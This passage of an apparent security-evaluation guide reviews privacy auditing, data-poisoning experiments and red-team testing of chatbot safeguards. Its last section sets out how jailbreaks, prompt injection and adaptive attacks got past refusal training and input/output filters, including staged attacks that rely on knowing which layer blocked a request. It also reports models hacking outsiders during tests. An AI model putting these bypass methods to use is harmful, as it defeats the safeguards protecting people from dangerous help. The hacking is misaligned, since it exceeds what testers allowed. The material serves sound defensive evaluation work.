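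The first step down removes the malicious dataset, but it also restores the normal learning rate and cuts the number of trials from 1,000,000 to 1,000. Any of these changes could lower the bound. Nasr, Song and colleagues say in their results that removing the influence of other examples tightened the bound "significantly", but in their conclusion they call the malicious dataset "only marginally more effective" than a real one. We can't tell from the experiment which description is right, because the two attackers had such different numbers of trials.

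The next step replaced the crafted gradient with crafted records, and the bound dropped noticeably. This step also replaced a distinguisher that inspects weights with one that measures loss, so some of the drop may come from a weaker test. Requiring the attacker to use the same record throughout then reduced the bound on the Purchase dataset from 0.37 to 0.25.

Hiding the intermediate models isolates a single advantage more clearly than any other step in the series, because the attacker still inserts the same kind of record. It made only a slight difference. But the adaptive attacker needs those models to design each new record, so access to them may help much more when combined with adaptive poisoning than it does alone.

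The last step replaces a crafted record with a random one, so the experiment measures the privacy of a typical patient instead of one whose record is unlike any other. A low result for the typical patient doesn't show that the unusual one is safe. The table also lists a change from the final model to its outputs, but this restriction had no effect on the measurement because both attackers use the same loss test.

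### A better calculation for the same attacker

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that much of the gap at the first step came from how it was measured. They report that the 2021 approach found a bound below 1 against a guarantee of 8 when the attacker inserted gradients into CIFAR-10 training. They gave an attacker the same powers and found bounds of 5.80 to 7.09.

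The earlier conversion is valid for any private algorithm, but it doesn't use the fact that DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise. For Gaussian noise, the lowest possible false negative rate at each false positive rate is known. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues give the example of Gaussian noise with a true ε of 1 and an attack with a false positive rate of 0.23 and a false negative rate of about 0.69. No attack can have a lower false negative rate at that false positive rate, but the earlier conversion gives an ε of only ln(0.31 / 0.23) ≈ 0.3.

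They instead estimate how far apart the two Gaussian distributions are:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FP) − Φ⁻¹(FN),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. The example gives about 0.24, close to the 0.25 that they associate with ε = 1. In full training, where random batches complicate the curve, they use a numerical approximation of it. The table shows their results for an attacker who inserts gradients while a large image classifier, a Wide ResNet, trains on CIFAR-10.

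| Guarantee | General formula | Curve for DP-SGD | Curve with a Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The attacker has the same powers in every column, so the low figures in the second column result from how they were calculated and don't show that ordinary photographs protect each other. For an attacker with this much access, the malicious dataset seems to be a marginal advantage.

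The new method also needs only two training runs, because it collects an observation at every step. It relies on the theory to combine the steps, so it can miss some faults in how a program selects its batches. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses a single run containing many inserted examples and recovers 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit.

These near-matches are less certain than the word "bound" suggests. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues chose the distinguisher's threshold using the same observations from which they calculated the bound, which they admit is technically invalid, though common. Modi and colleagues point out that several audits with nearly tight results used statistical shortcuts that can inflate the estimate. *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) takes a more cautious approach, using a confidence band for the whole curve that remains valid with a limited number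 of trials.

### Taking away the gradient and the intermediate models

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues next limited the attacker to inserting a record instead of a gradient, but still let the attacker see every training step. With a better method for crafting the record, the bounds were nearly tight for guarantees below 10 on a Wide ResNet. Much of the drop at this stage of the 2021 series therefore came from weak attacks, at least for that type of model. A large gap remained for a simpler network, and the experiments don't show whether that gap reflects real protection.

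Their third attacker could insert one record before training and see only the final model. They trained 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it and found a bound of about 1.6, compared with a guarantee of 8. Results on other data and models were much lower, and a dataset of random pixels gave no useful bound.

In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) got much higher bounds by also choosing worst-case initial weights. For a guarantee of 10, they measured 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. With only 1,000 training records, the figures rose to 7.21 and 6.95.

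Choosing the initial weights is an extra advantage, so the improvement doesn't prove that the 2023 attack was weak. A supplier of ready-made models might have this advantage, but an ordinary customer wouldn't. The higher figures for small datasets also suggest that other records may make the inserted one harder to detect when the attacker sees only the final model. An attacker who controls a gradient and watches every step seems to rely less on the dataset being small, so a small dataset may partly substitute for that access.

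There is stronger evidence that hiding the intermediate models offers little protection by itself. Modi and colleagues report that *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) obtained nearly tight results from the final model alone, with an attacker who could still insert gradients. *It's Our Loss* (2024) argues that hiding these models gives no extra privacy in general when the loss is non-convex, as it is for deep networks. Because a general guarantee must also cover unusual loss functions, this doesn't rule out extra protection for the ones engineers normally use.

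Nasr, Song and colleagues cite a proof that for convex models, a simpler class that excludes most neural networks, the final model leaks substantially less than all the training steps combined, so the gap is real protection for these models.

### When the measured leak exceeds the guarantee

A known limit also helps testers find programming errors. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues deliberately put faults in a DP-SGD program that claimed ε = 1.27 per step. When the program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, the audit found an ε above 35. When it added too little noise, the new calculation detected the fault at a true ε of 1.57, but the older ones missed it even at 2.17.

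The limit applies only to the algorithm that the proof describes. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that many programs run a slightly different one. The usual proof covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but the programs then divide that sum by the actual or expected batch size. Dividing by a fixed public number would reveal nothing new. But if Anna's record changes the divisor, it also slightly changes the amount of noise in every weight, and an attacker who examines enough weights can detect this.

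Wang and colleagues audited single training steps in four published methods, three of which use Meta's Opacus library, and found that all four leaked more than the usual guarantee allows. They used small datasets because a tight audit at realistic sizes requires too many resources, so the size of the problem in large systems is less clear. An auditor should still check that the program performs the calculation described in the proof before treating the guarantee as a known answer.

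### When an audit finds almost nothing

Very low results are hard to interpret. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an estimate of 0.086 for the language model Pythia-1b against a guarantee of 5. The standard deviation over four repetitions was only 0.021, but this consistency doesn't show that the attack was strong.

Modi and colleagues created a similar puzzle by adding a filter to DP-SGD. On the image datasets, the filter removes the five examples with the largest gradients from each class after every pass through the data. They prove that filtering leaves the guarantee unchanged. With a guarantee of 10, the privacy loss measured by an attack that inserts a specially crafted record fell from 3.46 to 0 on MNIST and from 2.93 to 0 on CIFAR-10. For an attack with a mislabelled MNIST image, it fell from 2.45 to 0.69.

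They also tried to design an image that would evade the filter. It stayed in training longer, but the filter always removed it before training ended. Without the filter, the new image gave a bound of 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the image they had started from. With the filter, the new image gave 0 and the original gave 0.65. The new image did worse than the original with or without the filter, so its failure is poor evidence that the filter works.

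An attacker who controls gradients can make the filter increase leakage. Modi and colleagues inserted 500 gradients of size 1 in one direction and 600 of size 5/6 in the other, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group, which left the second uncancelled, and the measured leakage rose from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures describe hundreds of records together, so they don't contradict the guarantee of 10 for one record. Modi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the attack with ordinary inputs because they couldn't control the size of the gradients reliably enough.

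They conclude that either the filter really reduces leakage to attackers who can only insert records, or current audits miss some of that leakage. A stronger attack with an inserted record could reveal missed leakage, but showing that the protection is real would require proving a tighter upper limit on leakage to these attackers.

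## Series on attackers who can alter training

The privacy auditors added records to the training data to find out how much the finished model would reveal, whereas an attacker who poisons a defence wants the finished model to make mistakes. An indiscriminate attack lowers the defence's overall accuracy, and testers measure how much it drops. A targeted attack makes the defence misjudge chosen inputs, such as a particular malicious app, and testers count how many of them it gets wrong.

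An attacker may control one training example in ten thousand or one in three, so testers have to choose what share to test as well as which assumptions to grant.

### Who controls the labels

Suciu and colleagues found that earlier targeted attacks required control of the labels. Other attacks, including some that planted backdoors in neural networks, assumed control of the whole training process. These assumptions make an attack easier to design and suit researchers who want to know the worst that poisoning could do. They also fit some insiders, such as a labelling contractor or a firm that trains models for other companies.

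Attacks that require control of the training labels don't fit an ordinary malware author. A malware author can probably get a program into an antivirus company's training data by releasing it, but the company's engineers decide whether to label it malicious. Suciu and colleagues therefore designed an attack that works without changing the labels.

They also checked whether attackers could expect to get the labels they wanted without controlling the labelling. They added features of malicious Android apps to harmless ones and submitted 19,632 of the results to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. In 7,785 cases, VirusTotal flagged the original app as malicious, although the dataset listed it as harmless. Of the other 11,847 altered apps, 10,536 (89%) were still labelled harmless. Controlling the labels would therefore have helped an attacker little in this case.

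### The FAIL model

Suciu and colleagues describe an attacker along four dimensions, abbreviated FAIL: features, algorithms, instances and leverage. Instances are training examples, and leverage is the set of features the attacker can change. They provide questions for the evaluator about each dimension.

| Dimension | Questions |
|---|---|
| Features | Which features can the defender keep secret? Can the attacker get their exact values? |
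| Algorithm | Does the attacker know the type of algorithm? Are the training procedure and the model's parameters secret? |
| Instances | Does the attacker know all of the training set, or part of it? Is that enough to train a good surrogate? |
| Leverage | Which features can the attacker change? What side effects do the changes have? |

The question about side effects matters when features depend on each other. For example, someone who posts messages on Twitter to change how often a word appears also changes the number of messages.

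When Suciu and colleagues applied the FAIL model to earlier papers, they found unstated assumptions. One poisoning attack on support vector machines, a common type of classifier, needed an attacker who knew and could change every feature, but its threat model mentioned neither requirement. The FAIL dimensions don't include the number of examples the attacker can plant, which Suciu and colleagues treat as a budget and hold constant for each task.

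### StingRay with fewer advantages

The StingRay attack starts from correctly labelled examples that resemble the target but belong to the class the attacker wants. It gives each example a few of the target's features, so that training on them together leads the model to misclassify the target. The attacker keeps adding examples until a surrogate model misclassifies the target or the budget runs out. Anything that makes the surrogate less accurate can therefore make the attacker stop too early or plant the wrong examples.

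The attack was tested on an Android malware detector with 545,333 features and on a neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Against the malware detector, the attacker could plant at most 425 apps, about 0.5% of the training set. The table gives the share of targets that the real model misclassified, counting only attacks that had worked on the surrogate.

| Restricted dimension | Malware detector | Image classifier |
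|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| Features | 3% when the attacker knew a fifth of them, 12% with three fifths | 71% when the attacker knew about a third of them, 63% with about three fifths |
| Algorithm | 33% with another training procedure, 35% with other settings | 65% with one layer fewer, 67% with narrower layers |
| Instances | 27% with a tenth of the training set, 21–29% with only similar data | 68% with 70% of the training set, 62–69% with a mixture of real and similar data |
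| Leverage | 32% when the attacker could change about 40% of the features | 70–78% with a quarter to three quarters of the pixels fixed |

Hiding features weakened the attack on the malware detector more than any other restriction. This ranking could simply reflect how severe the experimenters made each restriction, which was partly arbitrary, but an attacker who knew 60% of the features still did worse than one who had only 10% of the training data. Hiding features also seems to do more than stop the attacker from changing them, because an attacker who knew every feature but could change only 40% of them succeeded far more often than one with hidden features.

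With a fifth of the features, StingRay fooled the surrogate 79% of the time but the real detector only 3% of the time, a gap the attacker would not have noticed. An attacker who distrusted the surrogate might plant more examples than the surrogate seemed to require, and could then succeed more than 3% of the time.

None of the restrictions clearly mattered for the image classifier. Each experiment used 100 targets. If the true success rate were 70%, 95% of such experiments would produce results between about 61% and 79%, and all the image results lie in that range. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the attacker with fixed pixels reached 78% because smaller changes were less conspicuous, but the difference from 70% may be chance. If the difference is real, the unrestricted attack was not the best one available.

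Their experiments also help to explain the evasion attack on handwritten digits described earlier, in which the success rate fell from 80% to 3% when the attacker lost access to both the image border and the real model. Attackers who saw whole images but trained a surrogate on partly different data succeeded 18–19% of the time, so the surrogate seems to account for about 61 points of the fall and the hidden border for about 16. Most of the reduction therefore came from keeping the model and some of its data private, although Suciu and colleagues call feature secrecy the most prominent factor in reducing this attack's success.

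Leverage mattered more in two other applications. One system uses Twitter messages and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. The attacker could post messages but couldn't edit the databases or add vulnerabilities, and StingRay succeeded only 6% of the time. The other system predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. StingRay succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another, where the attacker could influence fewer features.

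So no single restriction was the most effective in every task. Limits on leverage may be the more dependable protection, because the 6% and 5% results came from attackers with full knowledge and so don't depend on secrecy.

Suciu and colleagues also tried defences that clean the training data. One removes any training example that noticeably reduces the model's overall performance. They could complete this test for 97 successful attacks on the malware detector. The defence stopped none of them, because each planted app did little harm by itself. A version that looked for examples affecting the target stopped 15%.

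### Participants as insiders

In federated learning, many participants train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of them. Each trains it on local data and returns the change in the weights, called an update, and the server averages the updates. Google has used this method to improve word prediction on its phone keyboard. Every participant is an insider in a limited sense, since they do part of the training even though they are outside the company.

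Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, examined indiscriminate attacks on federated learning. They distinguish an attacker who can change only the data on a device from one who breaks into the device and writes the update directly. Writing the update is much more powerful, because there may be no training data that would produce the same update, but it is also harder to do on many devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier experiments had assumed conditions very different from those they consider realistic for phones.

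| | Earlier experiments | Realistic for phones |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50–100 | Thousands to billions |
| Chosen in each round | All | A small fraction |
| Compromised share | 20–50% | Up to 0.1% with altered data, up to 0.01% with altered updates |

For an app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a basic phone at about $25, so buying that many would cost over $6 billion. Buying 0.01%, or 100,000 phones, would cost $2.5 million. A criminal might instead infect other people's phones, but would have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Someone with that much access could probably make more money by stealing passwords.

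They mention that an insider at the app's developer could more plausibly reach a share above 10%. But that person could probably also control the server, which the usual threat model rules out. An experiment with a 25% share and an honest server may therefore represent an attacker who is very rare in practice.

Shejwalkar and colleagues improved the known attacks and ran them with the smaller shares. Their introduction gives these accuracies for a server that simply averages the updates:

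| Dataset | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% of participants | Altered updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that even simple averaging is highly robust, which contradicts earlier claims that one compromised participant could stop the model from learning. The altered data did little harm, but the conclusion is harder to accept for altered updates. Losses of 9 or 10 points are large, and elsewhere they call a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system. Their results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points with altered data and 2 with altered updates.

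Their measure of damage may hide some of it, because it compares the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. If an altered update ruined the model halfway through training, the model's earlier accuracy would still count. This is a fair measure for a company that saves and releases the best version, but not for one that releases the latest.

Much of the robustness comes from the random choice of participants. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server chose 50 of 34,000 participants in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 selections in all. With a 0.01% share, the server would choose a compromised participant only 2.5 times on average during the whole of training. But Shejwalkar and colleagues note that production systems may choose up to 5,000 participants per round. At least one would then be compromised in

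1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

of rounds. They accept that choosing more participants makes altered updates more harmful when the server simply averages. The earlier claims about a single participant also make more sense in experiments where the server chose everyone every time.

The evidence is stronger for a server that uses norm-bounding, which shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size before averaging, much as DP-SGD clips gradients. With this defence, no attack at the realistic shares reduced accuracy by more than 1 point on any of the three datasets, and the same was true in most settings when the attacker controlled 1% of participants. When 0.1% of participants sent altered updates over 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5 points. More elaborate defences did no better overall at realistic shares, although they require far more computation.

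These results cover only attacks on general accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite work by Bhagoji and co-authors in which one participant made a simple averaging system misclassify a chosen input 100% of the time. They also report that a simple attack with wrongly labelled data can plant a backdoor despite leading defences. A company worried about targeted attacks would need a separate series.

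In federated learning among a few banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that altered customer data did no harm, even with simple averaging. They didn't test altered updates because they thought it unlikely that anyone would break into such an organisation for long enough, or that the organisation would risk breaking its contract. The experiments therefore don't show how much damage altered updates could do if this judgement about motives and security is wrong.

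### A network defender that learns from false reports

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) studied a defence that responds to attacks as well as detecting them. The defence is a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. It monitors a simulated network of 100 computers joined by 172 links, and can isolate a computer, reconnect it, or move a critical server somewhere safer. The attacker starts with a few compromised computers and tries to reach the server.

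The attacker poisons the defender's training by falsifying reports about which computers are compromised, so the defender learns worse responses. Han and colleagues tried four ways of interfering with training and used the most effective one in their main experiments.

In their 2018 paper, Han and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the whole network. They dropped this assumption in the 2019 paper, where the attacker knows 34 computers and 46 links in one setup and 51 computers and 80 links in the other. The attacker also has no access to the defender's model and has to train a surrogate, can falsify reports about only some computers, and can introduce at most two false reports of each kind per step. Han and colleagues name only the full view of the network as an assumption they removed, so the other restrictions may not be new.

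In the later paper, the attack could still mislead the defender when the attacker saw only part of the network, so a full view isn't necessary. Comparing this result with those from 2018 can't show how much a full view helps, because the two papers differ in the defence as well as the attacker. The later paper replaced the earlier defence, which worked poorly in the new setup.

Hiding part of the network also prevents the attacker from moving along unknown links or falsifying reports about unknown computers, and leaves less information for training the surrogate. Even without poisoning, the best strategy preserved 92 of the 100 computers against the attacker with the smaller view and 82 against the one with the larger view. Comparing only the final number of surviving computers would mix this difference with the effect of poisoning. To separate the two, testers need to measure each attacker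 with and without the false reports and compare the losses.

The new defence searches for reports that the attacker may have falsified and reverses them. Han and colleagues report that it reduced the damage even when the defender guessed the wrong number of false reports. The attack they describe does not account for this correction, so it is not adaptive.

### Contaminated data in a water-treatment plant

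The more recent *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) directly varies the attacker's share of the training data. It compares 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed. The detectors learn only from normal operation and flag readings that look different. If records of an attack get into the normal data, through tampering or an archiving mistake, a detector can learn to treat the attack as normal.

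The attacker knew the features and the general method but not the details of each model. Ozbek and colleagues added attack readings equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set, so the added readings made up at most about 9.1% of the enlarged set. They chose the readings at random or by similarity to the average normal reading. In a separate test, they added noise to existing normal readings, which had little effect at the one noise level they tried.

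They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows some of the results, with the worst score across all types and amounts of contamination.

| Detector | F1 with clean data | Worst F1 | Attacks missed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (neural network for sequences) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
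| Local outlier factor (compares density with neighbours) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Nearest neighbours (distance to similar readings) | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Principal component analysis (main patterns in the data) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Isolation forest (how easily random splits isolate a reading) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

Attacks make up about 12% of the readings, so a program that raised an alarm at every reading would score about 0.22. At their worst, the two detectors that rely on neighbours did no better than this. Random attack readings equal to just 1% of the training set were enough to lower the local outlier factor's score to about 0.40 and nearest neighbours' to about 0.34. In a test with clean data, both would have ranked above principal component analysis, which lost less than 0.05 under any contamination. Stability alone isn't enough, though, since the isolation forest missed 42%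 of attacks even with clean training data.

Choosing readings similar to normal ones requires more knowledge than choosing at random, but it often did less harm at small shares. This shows only that the selection rule was a poor use of the extra knowledge, and Ozbek and colleagues warn against concluding that random selection is the stronger attack in general. They did not try to find the most harmful readings for each detector, so the stable detectors could still fail against an attacker who did.

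The test design also affects the results. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided the readings at random, so readings taken moments apart could end up in both the training and test sets. The contaminated training data may therefore have included near-copies of the attacks in the test. This favours the attacker, though an insider who had already planned an attack could perhaps arrange something similar. But the researchers always set the alarm threshold with clean, correctly labelled data, which favours the defender. The losses could be larger if the same mistake or tampering affected those data too.

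### Poisoning without retraining

Some newer detectors retrieve stored examples when classifying, so an attacker can poison those examples without waiting for the next round of training. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion detector built around a language model. For each new connection, the system finds similar past connections in a database and gives them to the model, which decides whether the new one is malicious. An attacker who can write to the database can add malicious connections labelled as harmless.

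Apurba and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the database from 1% to 30%. They regard 1–5% as a rough model of a partly compromised outside data source, and 30% as an extreme test. Their defence ranks records lower if their content doesn't match their label. With it, the detector recovered all of its normal performance at 1% poisoning and a little over half at 30% (0.57, where 1 is full recovery).

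That normal performance was low. On a balanced set of 499 connections, the undefended detector had an average F1 of 0.27 across the classes, compared with 0.68 for a conventional classifier. The defence also relies on the attacker changing the label but leaving the rest of the record recognisable. An attacker who knew about the check might alter both, so the recovery figures are better evidence about this attack than about poisoning in general.

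The same percentage can mean very different amounts of work for an attacker. In a database of 2,000 records, 1% is 20 records, and Apurba and colleagues also ran a test with one or two. In the water-treatment data, 1% of the training set is about 2,800 readings, which someone with access to the archive might add in a single file. In a phone app with a billion users, 0.01% means controlling 100,000 devices. The company's testers allowed their attacker to add and label 1% of the training connections. They should also work out how many connections that is and who could add them, then repeat the experiment with smaller shares to find the smallest one that does damage.

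## Testing the safeguards of language models

Companies that offer capable chatbots usually put several defences between their users and dangerous information. Someone who wants help with a weapon has to get past all of them, but a tester can examine them together or separately. The tester's report therefore has to state which defences were running and what the attacker knew.

### The layers of a safeguard

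Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. An input filter, usually a smaller model, scores each request before the chatbot answers, and an output filter scores the answer before the user sees it. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, and the company can ban users whose requests keep triggering the filters.

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model gives help its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

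McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, describe the two filters as a wrapper around the model. Let *q* be the request and *m*(*q*) the model's answer. The input filter gives the request a score *f*ᵢ(*q*) between 0 and 1, and the output filter gives the answer a score *f*ₒ(*m*(*q*)). The user receives the answer only if

*f*ᵢ(*q*) < *t*ᵢ and *f*ₒ(*m*(*q*)) < *t*ₒ,

where *t*ᵢ and *t*ₒ are the filters' thresholds. Lower thresholds stop more attacks but also block more harmless requests. McKenzie and colleagues set theirs so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests. They consider this impractically high, so their experiments favoured the defender.

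In this design a filter can withhold an answer but never supply one, so switching a filter off can't lower the success rate of a given set of requests. But it changes the defence, which a series of tests should normally keep fixed. The success rate with the filter off is therefore an upper limit for those requests, not a measurement of the complete system.

### What developers give testers

| What the tester gets | Attackers who might have the same |
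|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone, if the developer publishes them; otherwise a thief or an insider |
| The filters' scores | An insider; an outsider can get scores from a similar filter |
| The name of the layer that blocked a request | Any user, if the service reveals it |
| Unlimited queries with no bans | In part, someone with many accounts |
| Knowledge of the safeguard's design | Current and former staff; readers of published descriptions |
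| A layer switched off | Normally nobody, unless the company makes a configuration error |

In September 2025, two developers described what they had given the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans and, in some tests, individual layers of the safeguards.

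Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists live filter scores, design documents and known vulnerabilities among the information testers received. Anthropic also supplied models with levels of protection from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as the protection increased. Both companies say this access helped testers find flaws, but they don't give success rates with and without each kind of access, so readers can't tell which kind helped most.

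Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with too little access may miss dangerous abilities. They describe three levels of access, from queries with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. They treat time as a separate resource. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas a real attacker could spend months on it. Extra access can partly make up for a short test, but a tester who knows a filter's weak points could leak them.

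Testers who remove a safeguard may need to add their own protections. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off the cybersecurity filters and allowed internet access in a test where models tried to hack outsiders. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

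Developers provide this access voluntarily, so a tester who runs a series on one model can't count on repeating it on the next. CAISI extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, and developers also supply versions with reduced guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release in September, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, the UK's AI minister said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

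### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign, but many had used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not designed for the defence. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, *The Attacker Moves Second* itself measured rates as low as 1% with a standard set of fixed attacks. It then adapted its attacks to each defence.

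| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text; repeats the user's request | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised safety instruction | 96% and 98% with two methods |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ; MetaSecAlign | Train the model to resist injected instructions | Every case tested; 96% |
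| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

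The last figure measures something different from the others. Data Sentinel's developers reported that it detected almost all attacks, but the researchers made the protected model perform the wrong task about as accurately as an unprotected model.

Most of these attacks didn't need the model's weights. Only one, against RPO, used gradients. In another method, an attacking model received the protected system's responses and a score for each attempt. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case, or 160 attempts. Against the filters, the automated search also received the filter's confidence score, which a deployed service might hide.

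More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it responded. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human testers collectively succeeded every time. The paper recommends using human testers alongside automated attacks, which is sensible, but the two figures don't compare one person with one program. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of defeating a defence, the chance that at least one would do so is

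1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The results are strong evidence against the original claims, but weaker evidence about attackers with fewer advantages. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work it took to break. An attacker who was limited to ten attempts, or who couldn't see the filter's score, might do much worse.

The MELON experiment varies the attacker's knowledge more directly. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker wasn't told about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and the program. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 points against an attacker who could keep trying. The experiment doesn't show how much secrecy would help against an attacker with only a few attempts.

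AISI also measures how much effort an attack takes. Its testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations, according to Computer Weekly. The success rate alone, 100% in both cases, would not have shown this improvement.

### One set of safeguards and three attackers

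McKenzie and colleagues tested a complete set of filters at more than one level of access. They protected an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, with an input filter and an output filter, and tested these with requests whose answers could help someone cause severe harm.

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rewords requests persuasively, with no attempt to evade the filters | 0% |
| Prepares the attack on a surrogate system and can't tell which layer blocks a request | 33% |
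| Can tell which layer of the real system blocked each request | 71% |

A company that ran only the first test would have concluded that its safeguards stopped everything. The other two attackers attacked the layers in stages, which requires knowing which layer blocked a request. Claude Opus 4 disclosed this, and users could infer it for GPT-5. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike.

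That change wouldn't necessarily reduce the success rate from 71% to 33%, because the two experiments differ in other ways. Preparing the stronger attack took 507 hours on a high-end processor, compared with 15 hours for the surrogate attack, which might have succeeded more often with more time. But McKenzie and colleagues chose the surrogate attack's best versions by testing them on separate parts of the real system, which the attacker in the table couldn't do. The 71% is also the best result from four versions. A cleaner comparison would give both attackers the same budget and enforce the limits on access during preparation as well as in the final test.

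The attacker in AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* sees only whether the filter blocks each request, with no confidence score, which is less information than the attacker gets in most of the experiments above. AISI tested an automated attack on the input filter for GPT-5 and on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human testing with only one fully successful attack. AISI graded answers to harmful biology questions by checking for specific technical details.

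| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5 input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Queries used to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Approximate cost | $330 | $210 |

The average score against Constitutional Classifiers rose from 0% before the attack to 68% with the attack and better questioning of the model. Hiding a filter's scores therefore doesn't stop an attacker who can send enough queries. More queries may make up for not seeing the scores, but only a series of tests on the same filter could measure how far one replaces the other.

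The low cost alone understates the difficulty of the attack. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. OpenAI had also exempted the testers' accounts from bans. If a service blocked half of the attacker's 800,000 queries and banned each account after 50 blocked queries, the attacker would need 8,000 accounts. Both companies have since developed measures against this attack.

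### Publicly known attacks

At the other end of the scale, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models against combinations of mostly public techniques, without adapting them to a model's responses. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

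| Model, tested in July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

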